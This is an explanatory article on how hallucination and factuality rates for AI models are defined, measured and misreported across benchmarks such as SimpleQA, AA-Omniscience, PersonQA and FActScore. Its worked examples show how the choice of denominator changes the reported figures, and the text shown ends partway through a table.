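# Factuality and hallucination metrics in frontier AI model releases, 2023 to 2026

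## What a hallucination rate counts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, such as an invented court case or a wrong date. These statements are called hallucinations. When companies release a new model, they often publish the percentage of the time it hallucinates, usually called the hallucination rate. Independent groups also publish their own rates.

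Hallucination rates use different denominators from test to test. Some groups divide the number of false answers by all the questions they asked, while others divide it by the questions the model tried to answer, or by the responses that were not correct. Depending on that choice, the same set of answers can yield a rate of 37%, 39% or 86%.

### Errors about the world and errors about a document

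What counts as an error is also somewhat ambiguous. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in separating factuality errors, which conflict with checkable facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model received. A response is grounded if it agrees with a supplied document, so it can easily be grounded without being true, or true without being grounded. Suppose a company's annual report misprints its $400 million revenue as $40 million, and a user asks a model to summarize the report. A summary that repeats the $40 million figure is grounded but false, while one that gives $400 million without noting the correction is true but unsupported by the document.

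A grounding test therefore needs the document as well as the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs one for legal work, which it describes on the page for its main hallucination test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The legal test compares each piece of work with the task's source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it satisfies every other criterion. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a stricter standard in a stress test of 100 questions without supporting text. It counts every reply as a hallucination unless the model abstains, by declining to answer or admitting ignorance, so presumably even a true answer counts as one.

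Designers of factuality tests also have to decide whether the model may look things up. In a closed-book test, it answers from memory, without search or supplied documents. AA-Omniscience works this way, and OpenAI labeled one of its GPT-5 charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a substantial gap between answers from memory and answers with search, and concludes that tools with web access are more trustworthy. A closed-book rate is therefore a poor guide to the errors of a chatbot that searches before it replies. It still has some relevance to such a chatbot, because a model has to know enough to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a model that mistakes the abbreviation MCP, which in software usually means "Model Context Protocol", for "Multi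 Client Persistence" and searches for the wrong thing.

### Where the figures appear

Readers mostly see these numbers in a launch post, the developer's announcement of a model to customers and the press. The developer usually also publishes a system card (some developers call it a model card), a longer document that reports the model's tests and risks. Researchers and careful business buyers read it to learn how the developer got its numbers. Leaderboards, often run by outsiders such as Artificial Analysis, rank many models on the same test. Customers use them to choose a model, and developers care about them because a high rank helps them win customers and sometimes hire engineers.

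OpenAI changed the published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra twice after launching the model in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. The rate was 4.2% at first, fell to 2% when OpenAI republished the post a few hours later, and then returned to 4.2%. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the exact model version and how the run is set up. That may well be true, but a few points of noise is as large as a rate near 4%. The system card should have explained what the rate meant, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found "barely any details about the evaluation" in it, and it omitted even the number of test items.

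### From grades to rates

The simplest tests ask short questions with one known answer. A second language model, the LLM grader, compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes three grades for one such test, OpenAI's SimpleQA: correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "I don't know" and a suggestion to look it up online both count as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst and adds, with a hedge, that van Dijk scored too is incorrect, because a hedged claim can still contradict the reference answer.

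AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a fourth grade, "partly correct", for answers that are accurate but less detailed than the question asked for. In one example, a question about the energy content of coal coke has a reference answer of 24.8. A reply of 25 is partly correct, while 28.0 is incorrect. The model is also instructed that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, which probably raises the number of abstentions.

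Let c be the number of correct replies, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The number of questions is N = c + p + i + a, and the number of attempts is T = c + p + i. The common measures are then:

- Accuracy = c / N
- Errors over all questions = i / N
- Errors over attempts = i / T
- Errors over non-correct replies = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / N
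- SimpleQA F-score = 2c / (N + T)

Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it treats a wrong answer and a blank alike. Errors divided by attempts, which Terven and colleagues call selective risk, is the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has offered one. This is arguably what someone reading a chatbot's answer most wants to know. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as errors divided by all non-correct replies, which include partial answers and non-answers as well as errors.

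The last two formulas fold right and wrong answers into one number. Wei and colleagues built the F-score as the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions (c / N) and correct answers among attempts (c / T). A harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so the F-score is 2 / (N/c + T/c), which simplifies to 2c / (N + T). A wrong answer hurts it only by enlarging T. They also proposed an alternative with an explicit fine: one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and some chosen penalty for an error. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty at one point, and the result, scaled to run from −100 to 100, is the net score. (They called it the Omniscience Index at the time.)

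### Two models and a hundred questions

Suppose two models take the same closed-book test of 100 questions, and no reply is partly correct. Model A answers nearly every question, while Model B knows less and abstains on almost half. The last column shows Model B after further training has taught it the answers to 30 of the questions it had abstained on.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B after training |
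|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 40 | 70 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 12 | 12 |
| Abstained | 6 | 48 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 40% | 70% |
| Errors over all questions | 37% | 12% | 12% |
| Errors over attempts | 39% | 23% | 15% |
| Errors over non-correct replies | 86% | 20% | 40% |
| Net score | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| F-score | 58.8 | 52.6 | 76.9 |

In the first two columns, Model A does better on accuracy and the F-score, while Model B does better on the net score and every version of the error rate. A developer could honestly present either model as the better one by choosing which row to report.

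Choosing a row means deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. With a penalty of k points per error, Model A scores 57 − 37k and Model B scores 40 − 12k, so they tie at k = 0.68. Model A is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. That seems a reasonable assumption for a pub quiz, but not for questions about drug doses. With a penalty of 9, which Wei and colleagues use as an illustration, both models score far below zero, so each would do better by declining to answer every question.

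The two columns for Model B show its results before and after training, which gave it 30 more correct answers and no new false ones. Accuracy, net score and F-score all rise, and errors over attempts fall. Yet the hallucination rate, in Artificial Analysis' sense, doubles from 20% to 40%. The number of false answers stays at 12, but the denominator includes abstentions and excludes correct answers. When Model B correctly answers 30 questions it used to abstain on, the rate goes from 12 out of 60 to 12 out of 30.

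Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to measure. The rate describes how a model behaves on the questions it fails to answer correctly, and false answers make up a larger share of Model B's remaining failures than they did before. If training had turned the same proportion of false answers and abstentions into correct answers (6 of the 12 and 24 of the 48), the rate would have stayed at 20%. But the rate can rise even when a model gives users no new false answers and many more correct ones.

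The effect carries over to the company's general index of model intelligence. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in that index, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Model B's new knowledge would add 3 points to its index score through accuracy and subtract 1 through the hallucination rate.

### Why 86% does not mean wrong 86% of the time

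Model A's results are close to those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model scored 57% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 20 on the net score. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, about 37 in every 100 questions. The model abstained or gave partly correct replies on the other 6 or so. The article put the hallucination rate at 85.53% and stated the denominator correctly.

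Much of the coverage was less careful. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) printed 86% beside the 57% accuracy without explaining what the 86% was a share of. The two figures cannot both be shares of all questions, because they add up to more than 100%. The blog Live in the Future derived "1.51 false-confident answers for every correct one", evidently by dividing 86 by 57. The model answered 37% of questions wrongly, so the correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65 false answers for each correct one. However, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) warned that the figure did not mean that most of the model's answers were hallucinations, and Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* made the same point about a Google model with a 91% rate.

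A grader can tell that a reply was not correct, but not what the model knew. Vice wrote that Gemini 3 Flash makes up an answer in 91% of the cases where it doesn't know one, and Artificial Analysis uses similar language. Even this careful wording assumes something the grader can't check. The rate counts bluffs, but it also counts false answers that repeat a popular misconception that appeared many times in the training data.

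The same subtraction works for newer models. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for version 1.1 of the test, which has different questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Subtracting 46 from 68 gives 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those 22 are about 69% of the 32 replies that were not correct, and that share is the hallucination rate.

Low rates are easy to misread in the same way. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' own page lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for a sibling model, Gemini 4 Argon. Whichever figure is right for Carbon, it is a share of non-correct replies rather than all replies. Voss's 4.2% is also unrelated to the 4.2% in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, which came from OpenAI's internal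 test.

The misreading can also make a model look better than it is. Model B gives 52 answers, of which 12, or 23%, are false. Its hallucination rate is 20%, so a reader might think that only one in five of its answers is false. With no partly correct replies, the misreading has this effect whenever a model abstains more often than it answers correctly.

### Other meanings of the same words

Academic papers also use "hallucination rate" for different formulas. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides errors by all questions. Two small models it tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave acceptable replies 38.80% of the time but had hallucination rates of 30.00% and 58.67%, because the Llama model abstained far more. With Artificial Analysis' denominator, the same replies would give rates of 49% and 96%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical test, is closer to Artificial Analysis: it divides wrong answers,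 excluding refusals, by all incorrect responses, including refusals. The meaning of "accuracy" also varies. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024) adopts the SimpleQA measures but uses "accuracy" for the F-score, which would give Model A an accuracy of 58.8 instead of 57.

A long answer may contain dozens of factual claims, so evaluators must also choose whether to count errors by claim or by answer. A claim-level error rate is the number of false claims divided by all the claims in a set of answers. A response-level error rate is the number of answers with at least one false claim divided by all answers. The response-level rate is usually much higher. If each answer contains 20 claims and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about a third of the answers will contain an error (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents doing legal work, reports the share of runs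 with at least one hallucination. It adds a second measure, of density, because the first treats a run with one type of hallucination and a run with ten as equally bad.

All of these measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. A developer could reduce most hallucination rates to zero by training a model to decline every question. Such a model would have a net score of 0 on AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

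## Short factual questions answered from memory

Closed-book tests made of short questions are cheap to run and easy to grade, so they are convenient for developers to report at launch. But test builders usually want the questions to be hard for current models, so they pick ones that some of those models got wrong. This raises error rates and makes comparisons between models less straightforward than they look.

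### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest version replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had expected something like this, because a model that learns to imitate text from the web also learns the web's myths, and larger models are better imitators.

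The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statements, so "No comment" passed. The model gave answers that were both true and informative to 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the person.

The team threw out questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The filtering probably made GPT-3 look somewhat worse than it was, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect of model size, because the effect also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a family of models the team had not filtered against.

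AI developers soon reported TruthfulQA results in their release papers. DeepMind tested Gopher, OpenAI tested WebGPT and InstructGPT, and Anthropic tested an early model. Lin and colleagues collected the results in an appendix. These models did better than GPT-3 but trailed the human participant by a wide margin.

Many later papers used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no grader but had a serious flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions, because the true answers look different from the false ones. According to *Judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* introduced a two-option version in which the right and wrong answers have a similar format and length.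 Models scored about the same on both versions, so they had probably not been exploiting the cues much.

TruthfulQA seems to have declined mainly because models caught up with it. Its creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was probably close to human level on the new version. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among saturated tests, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to separate them. The questions and answers had also been public since 2021, and later models may well have trained on them.

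### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 as a harder replacement for older trivia tests. It has 4,326 questions, mostly about obscure facts, such as the day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold. Wei and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A trainer (OpenAI's word for a human annotator) wrote a question with a single, unchanging answer and linked to a web page that supported it. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would fail, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. The trainer had to ask "which city" or "which company".
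2. The trainer graded replies to the question from four OpenAI models. If none of the four was incorrect, the trainer had to write a different question.
3. ChatGPT classifiers looked for questions that broke the rules, for instance by not specifying units, and sent them back for revision.
4. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept it only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.
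5. As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 questions picked at random.

The third trainer's answers did not match on 56 of the 1,000 questions. Fifteen of these mismatches were grader errors and 13 were the trainer's errors. The other 28 revealed real problems with the questions, and OpenAI based its estimate of a 3% error rate on them. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, but the exhibition had shown it in two different years.

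The estimated error rate of 3% may be too low, because three people who consult the same web page will all repeat its mistakes, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. An error rate of this size hardly matters when the best model scores 43%, but it would matter a lot when comparing two models that score above 90%.

The grader, a ChatGPT model, uses a page of rules and examples. It ignores typos in names and accepts "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife. The rules for numbers are less clear. A reply has to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, yet one of the examples accepts 1.75 meters for a height of 1.73 meters. Still, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades.

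Six of the eight models in the launch results scored as follows, in percent:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 29.3 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

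GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it answered nearly every question. Per 100 questions, it gave about 9 more correct answers than Claude and about 25 more false ones. If the score were correct answers minus false ones, Claude would get −7 and GPT-4o −23, and all eight models would be below zero.

Wei and colleagues show that a guess always raises the expected F-score if it has at least a 50% chance of being right, but less likely guesses can raise it too. Suppose a model has c correct answers from T attempts at N questions, and a further guess has probability q of being right. The guess changes the expected F-score from 2c / (N + T) to 2(c + q) / (N + T + 1), which is higher when q is greater than c / (N + T). That threshold is half the model's current F-score. For GPT-4o, any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised the expected F-score.

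Wei and colleagues also used SimpleQA to measure calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When asked to give a confidence percentage with each answer, the models consistently overstated their confidence. When each question was repeated 100 times, the share of repeats on which o1-preview gave its most common answer roughly matched its accuracy, so the consistency of its answers was a better guide to its uncertainty than its stated confidence.

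### Questions chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong

The four models in step 2 were all versions of GPT-4 for most of the data collection. SimpleQA therefore contains more questions that GPT-4 in particular gets wrong than a neutral set of equally obscure questions would.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 candidate questions correctly. Both answer 45 correctly, both miss 25, and each answers 15 that the other misses. If the test builder keeps only the 40 questions that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 15 out of 40, or 38%. The real filter was much milder, since it kept a question if at least one of four replies was wrong, but it also puts the first model at a disadvantage.

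Wei and colleagues were aware of the problem and used Claude's results as a check. Claude also scored low, which is good evidence that the questions are hard for models in general, but not that they are equally hard for every model. GPT-4o answered more of them correctly than any Claude model despite its disadvantage, so its lead in knowledge was, if anything, larger than the table shows.

The same effect may account for some of the early improvement on any test of this kind. A successor to GPT-4 that knew just as much, but had different gaps, would score higher on SimpleQA than GPT-4 did. The filter also selected for difficult questions, so one shouldn't expect anything like GPT-4o's 61% error rate in ordinary use.

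### SimpleQA Verified

In September 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google published a smaller, cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. They had found that 119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and seven were about which *South Park* episode something happened in. They attribute this repetition to the incentives of the trainers who wrote the questions. Some reference links were dead or irrelevant, including one that led to an NFT. Almost a third of the original answers were dates, compared with 22% in the new version, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*.

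The team cut the set in stages, and tracked the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it went:

| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Start with SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
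| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the filter models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the questions were removed for reasons unrelated to wrong answers, including 809 removed by restrictions on source sites. The step that dealt with conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier steps probably concentrated the bad questions. When the team had to choose between similar questions, it preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and if a reference answer is wrong, good models will be marked incorrect even when they are right.

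The grading rules changed too. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282. OpenAI's grader marked a reply of 8,333 incorrect, while the new grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Grading changes like this alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost two points on the same 1,073 questions. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as not attempted, whereas OpenAI's prompt treated it as incorrect, so a model that hedges this way would have a lower error rate on the new test even if its replies stayed the same.

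The average F-score across the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested barely changed. Removing faulty questions made the test easier, but selecting difficult ones made it harder again. Only four models had statistically significant changes: o4-mini gained 2.9 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.5, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to filter the questions, and the two Claude models are newer relatives of another. This is roughly the pattern to expect from selecting difficult questions, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relative of the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points.

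Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an F-score of 55.6, and Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 28.3. Claude attempted only 36% of the questions, but 54% of its answers were right, close to Gemini's 56%. Claude gave false answers to about 16% of all the questions, and Gemini to about 44%. With search tools, models got nearly everything right.

Developers still use the test, and *Thomson* (2026), a model report from August 2026, includes its F-score. But cleaning neither stops a fixed, public list of questions from aging nor widens its coverage. SimpleQA is in English, for example, so *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) built a separate set for Chinese. *KGHaluBench* tries to solve the aging problem by drawing new questions from a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), and it adjusts scores for how well known each entity is. Its answers are longer and harder to grade. Its two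 automatic checks agreed with human judges 79% and 88% of the time, well below the near-perfect agreement that Wei and colleagues found for SimpleQA.

### PersonQA

OpenAI has also reported hallucination rates on PersonQA, an unpublished internal test. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes the test in one sentence, as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people that measures accuracy on attempted answers. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) adds that there are 18 categories of facts. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI releases, found no further details. Outsiders don't know how many questions there are, which people they concern, or how the grader treats a hedged or incomplete reply.

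Readers have to work out the denominator themselves. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) refers to attempted answers, and gives the larger model an accuracy of 29.8% and a hallucination rate of 49.1%. If both were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, but they add up to 79%. Presumably both are shares of all questions, and the model abstained on the remaining 21%.

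Reported figures for the same model also differ between documents. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 48% for o4-mini in April 2025 and 36% in August, with accuracy at 36% both times. It warned in the April card that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those at launch, which could explain the change. But without the questions or the grading prompt, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model or the test changed.

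OpenAI has disclosed at least one fault in PersonQA's answer key. Its deep research system, which searches the web, had a hallucination rate of 13% on the test, but some of the supposed errors were correct when inspected. The system had found more children of a well-known person than the outdated answer key listed. SimpleQA's rule against answers that change over time is meant to prevent this problem.

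Keeping the questions secret makes them much less likely to end up in training data. OpenAI could still publish the number of questions, the grading rules and a few examples with little risk.

### Things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) needs no answer key because it asks about things that don't exist. Any explanation of such a thing is a hallucination, so the grader only has to decide whether the model abstained. Denying that the thing exists counts as abstaining. The hallucination rate is the share of all queries on which the model did not abstain.

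The benchmark has 62,411 invented names. To make a technical term, a program splices existing words together and swaps the result into a real term. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event or a work, it joins a common pattern to an unrelated phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, books and papers, and discarded every name that appeared there.

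They asked about each name in several ways. Some prompts ask directly whether it exists. Others take its existence for granted and ask what it means, when it began or where it happened. Six small open models hallucinated on 16.2% of the direct questions and 33.4% of the questions about meaning. Results on smaller subsets show how much the gap varies:

| Hallucination rate, % of queries | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what does it mean? |
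|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost always denied that an invented term existed when asked directly, yet it explained more than half of them when asked what they meant. Jung and Gonen think models tend to go along with what a question presupposes. This seems right for gpt-oss-20b, but it doesn't hold for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better on the direct question when the entities were invented. Some of the good results on direct questions may also reflect a general tendency to say no to anything unfamiliar. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real, common ones.

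People rarely ask chatbots about invented names, so the test is useful mainly if it predicts behavior on real questions. Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare real names (0.755) but only weakly with those on common ones (0.322). The abstention rate can miss falsehoods, since 11 of the 64 abstentions they read also contained a false claim about something related. They also note that web search often helps chatbots recognize an invented name. Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the strongest model they tested, dates from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

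### The same fact in a longer answer

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), left open whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, both alone and as part of a more complex request. The answers often did not match. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, then get it wrong in an account of his life. In the long answers, accuracy depended on where a fact appeared, and errors tended to follow errors. A low error rate on short questions is therefore weak evidence that longer answers are accurate, even when they contain the same facts.

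## Long answers checked claim by claim

A biography of a few paragraphs can easily contain 30 or 40 factual claims, some true and some false. SimpleQA's grades don't suit an answer like that, because a single wrong date would make the whole biography incorrect. Evaluators therefore check long answers one claim at a time, usually in four steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the answer.
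2. A grader, usually also a language model, looks for evidence about each claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the open web.
3. The grader labels each claim, for instance as true, false or unsure.
4. The evaluator turns the labels into a percentage, such as false claims divided by all claims.

The appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains instructions for a grader of this kind. In the example given there, a two-sentence description of Barack Obama is split into six claims, including that he is an American politician, that he is an attorney and that he was president from 2009 to 2017. Each claim counts equally, so a wrong date raises the error rate as much as a wrong profession. The error rate also depends on how finely the grader splits the text. One false claim in six is a rate of 17%, but if the grader had found ten claims in the same two sentences, the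 rate would be 10%.

### FActScore

Much of this method comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split the answers into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them against English Wikipedia. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

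An answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported. A model's FActScore is the average over the answers it gives, so requests it declines don't count. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%.

Perplexity's score seems low for a system that could have copied from the right Wikipedia page. Part of the reason is that annotators could also label claims irrelevant, and the score evidently counts those claims in the denominator. The labels for Perplexity were 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported and 14.8% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the rest. Dividing 64.9 by the sum of the three gives the published 71.5%. Without the irrelevant claims, the score would have been about 85%.

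An unsupported claim isn't always false. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that three were annotation errors and five were subjective statements. In seven other cases, annotators had rejected a claim after reading the whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't include something that it should have if the claim were true. That inference is usually sensible for a famous actor's films, but less so for someone with a three-paragraph page.

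Scores also depend on which people are chosen. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors toward the end of their answers, perhaps because well-known facts tend to come first and early mistakes lead to later ones.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per answer, so the team built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model to judge each claim. It estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%. Individual labels may be less reliable, because a true claim marked false and a false claim marked true cancel out in the overall score.

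FActScore does not measure recall, meaning how much of the relevant information an answer includes. A biography with only one correct sentence and nothing else gets 100%.

### LongFact and the length of an answer

Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues introduced LongFact in 2024, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers about particular objects, such as people and places, or about broader concepts. They graded the answers with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. For each claim, SAFE has a language model write up to five Google queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. The model then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues point out in *HalluHard* (2026) that SAFE reads only the short search snippets. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the web page, or accept a false one because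 a snippet is ambiguous.

LongFact's main measure, F1@K, rewards an answer for containing up to K supported claims, where K stands for the amount of detail a reader wants. With S supported claims and U unsupported ones:

- Precision P = S / (S + U)
- Recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 64, an answer with 40 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones has a precision of 95% and a recall of 63%, so its F1@64 is 75%. An answer with 64 supported claims and 8 unsupported ones has a lower precision, 89%, but its recall is 100% and its F1@64 is 94%. The second answer therefore scores higher despite having four times as many unsupported claims. This ranking is reasonable for a reader who wants a thorough overview, but not for one who will act on any single claim.

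Results from the original test show the same trade-off. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, which implies roughly 39 supported claims in a typical answer. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0, but its score fell to 66.4 when K was 178, so changing K can affect the score more than changing the model.

The standard procedure also adds to each prompt an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible, as *FactAlign* (2024) describes. Few people ask for that, so LongFact answers are probably longer than most answers in ordinary use. *FactAlign* used Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims, so the choice of search source seems to affect counts of unsupported claims more.

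### OpenAI's test on ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI used a more realistic set of prompts when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It describes them as representative of real ChatGPT conversations, but doesn't explain how it chose them, how many there were or what topics they covered. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the prompts themselves, but disclosing how many there were would pose little privacy risk.

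The models could browse the web, as ChatGPT does by default. The grader, a language model with web access, looked for minor and major factual errors. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the system card. The last row follows from them if every claim was either correct or incorrect.

| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
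|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a minor or major error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Incorrect claims per answer (calculated) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The model gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. Both new models had much lower error rates than their predecessors but also made fewer correct claims per answer.

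The drop in the number of claims explains little of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3. If gpt-5-thinking had made this smaller number of claims at o3's error rate, its answers would have averaged about 1.0 incorrect claims instead of 0.3.

The evidence for gpt-5-main is weaker. It made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims per answer than GPT-4o, but also 0.9 fewer correct ones. Deleting 1.3 claims from each GPT-4o answer would produce the same figures if about 30% of the deleted claims were false. A model could do this by leaving out the claims it was least sure of, without knowing any more than before. Users may well prefer such answers, but the lower error rate does not prove that gpt-5-main knows more.

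OpenAI also tested its models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, using o3 to grade the answers. The grader checked claims in batches of ten and could make up to three web searches for each claim. The hallucination rates with browsing come from OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, and those without browsing come from the companion chart.

| Incorrect claims, % of all claims | gpt-5-thinking, search | gpt-5-thinking, no search | o3, search | o3, no search |
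|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
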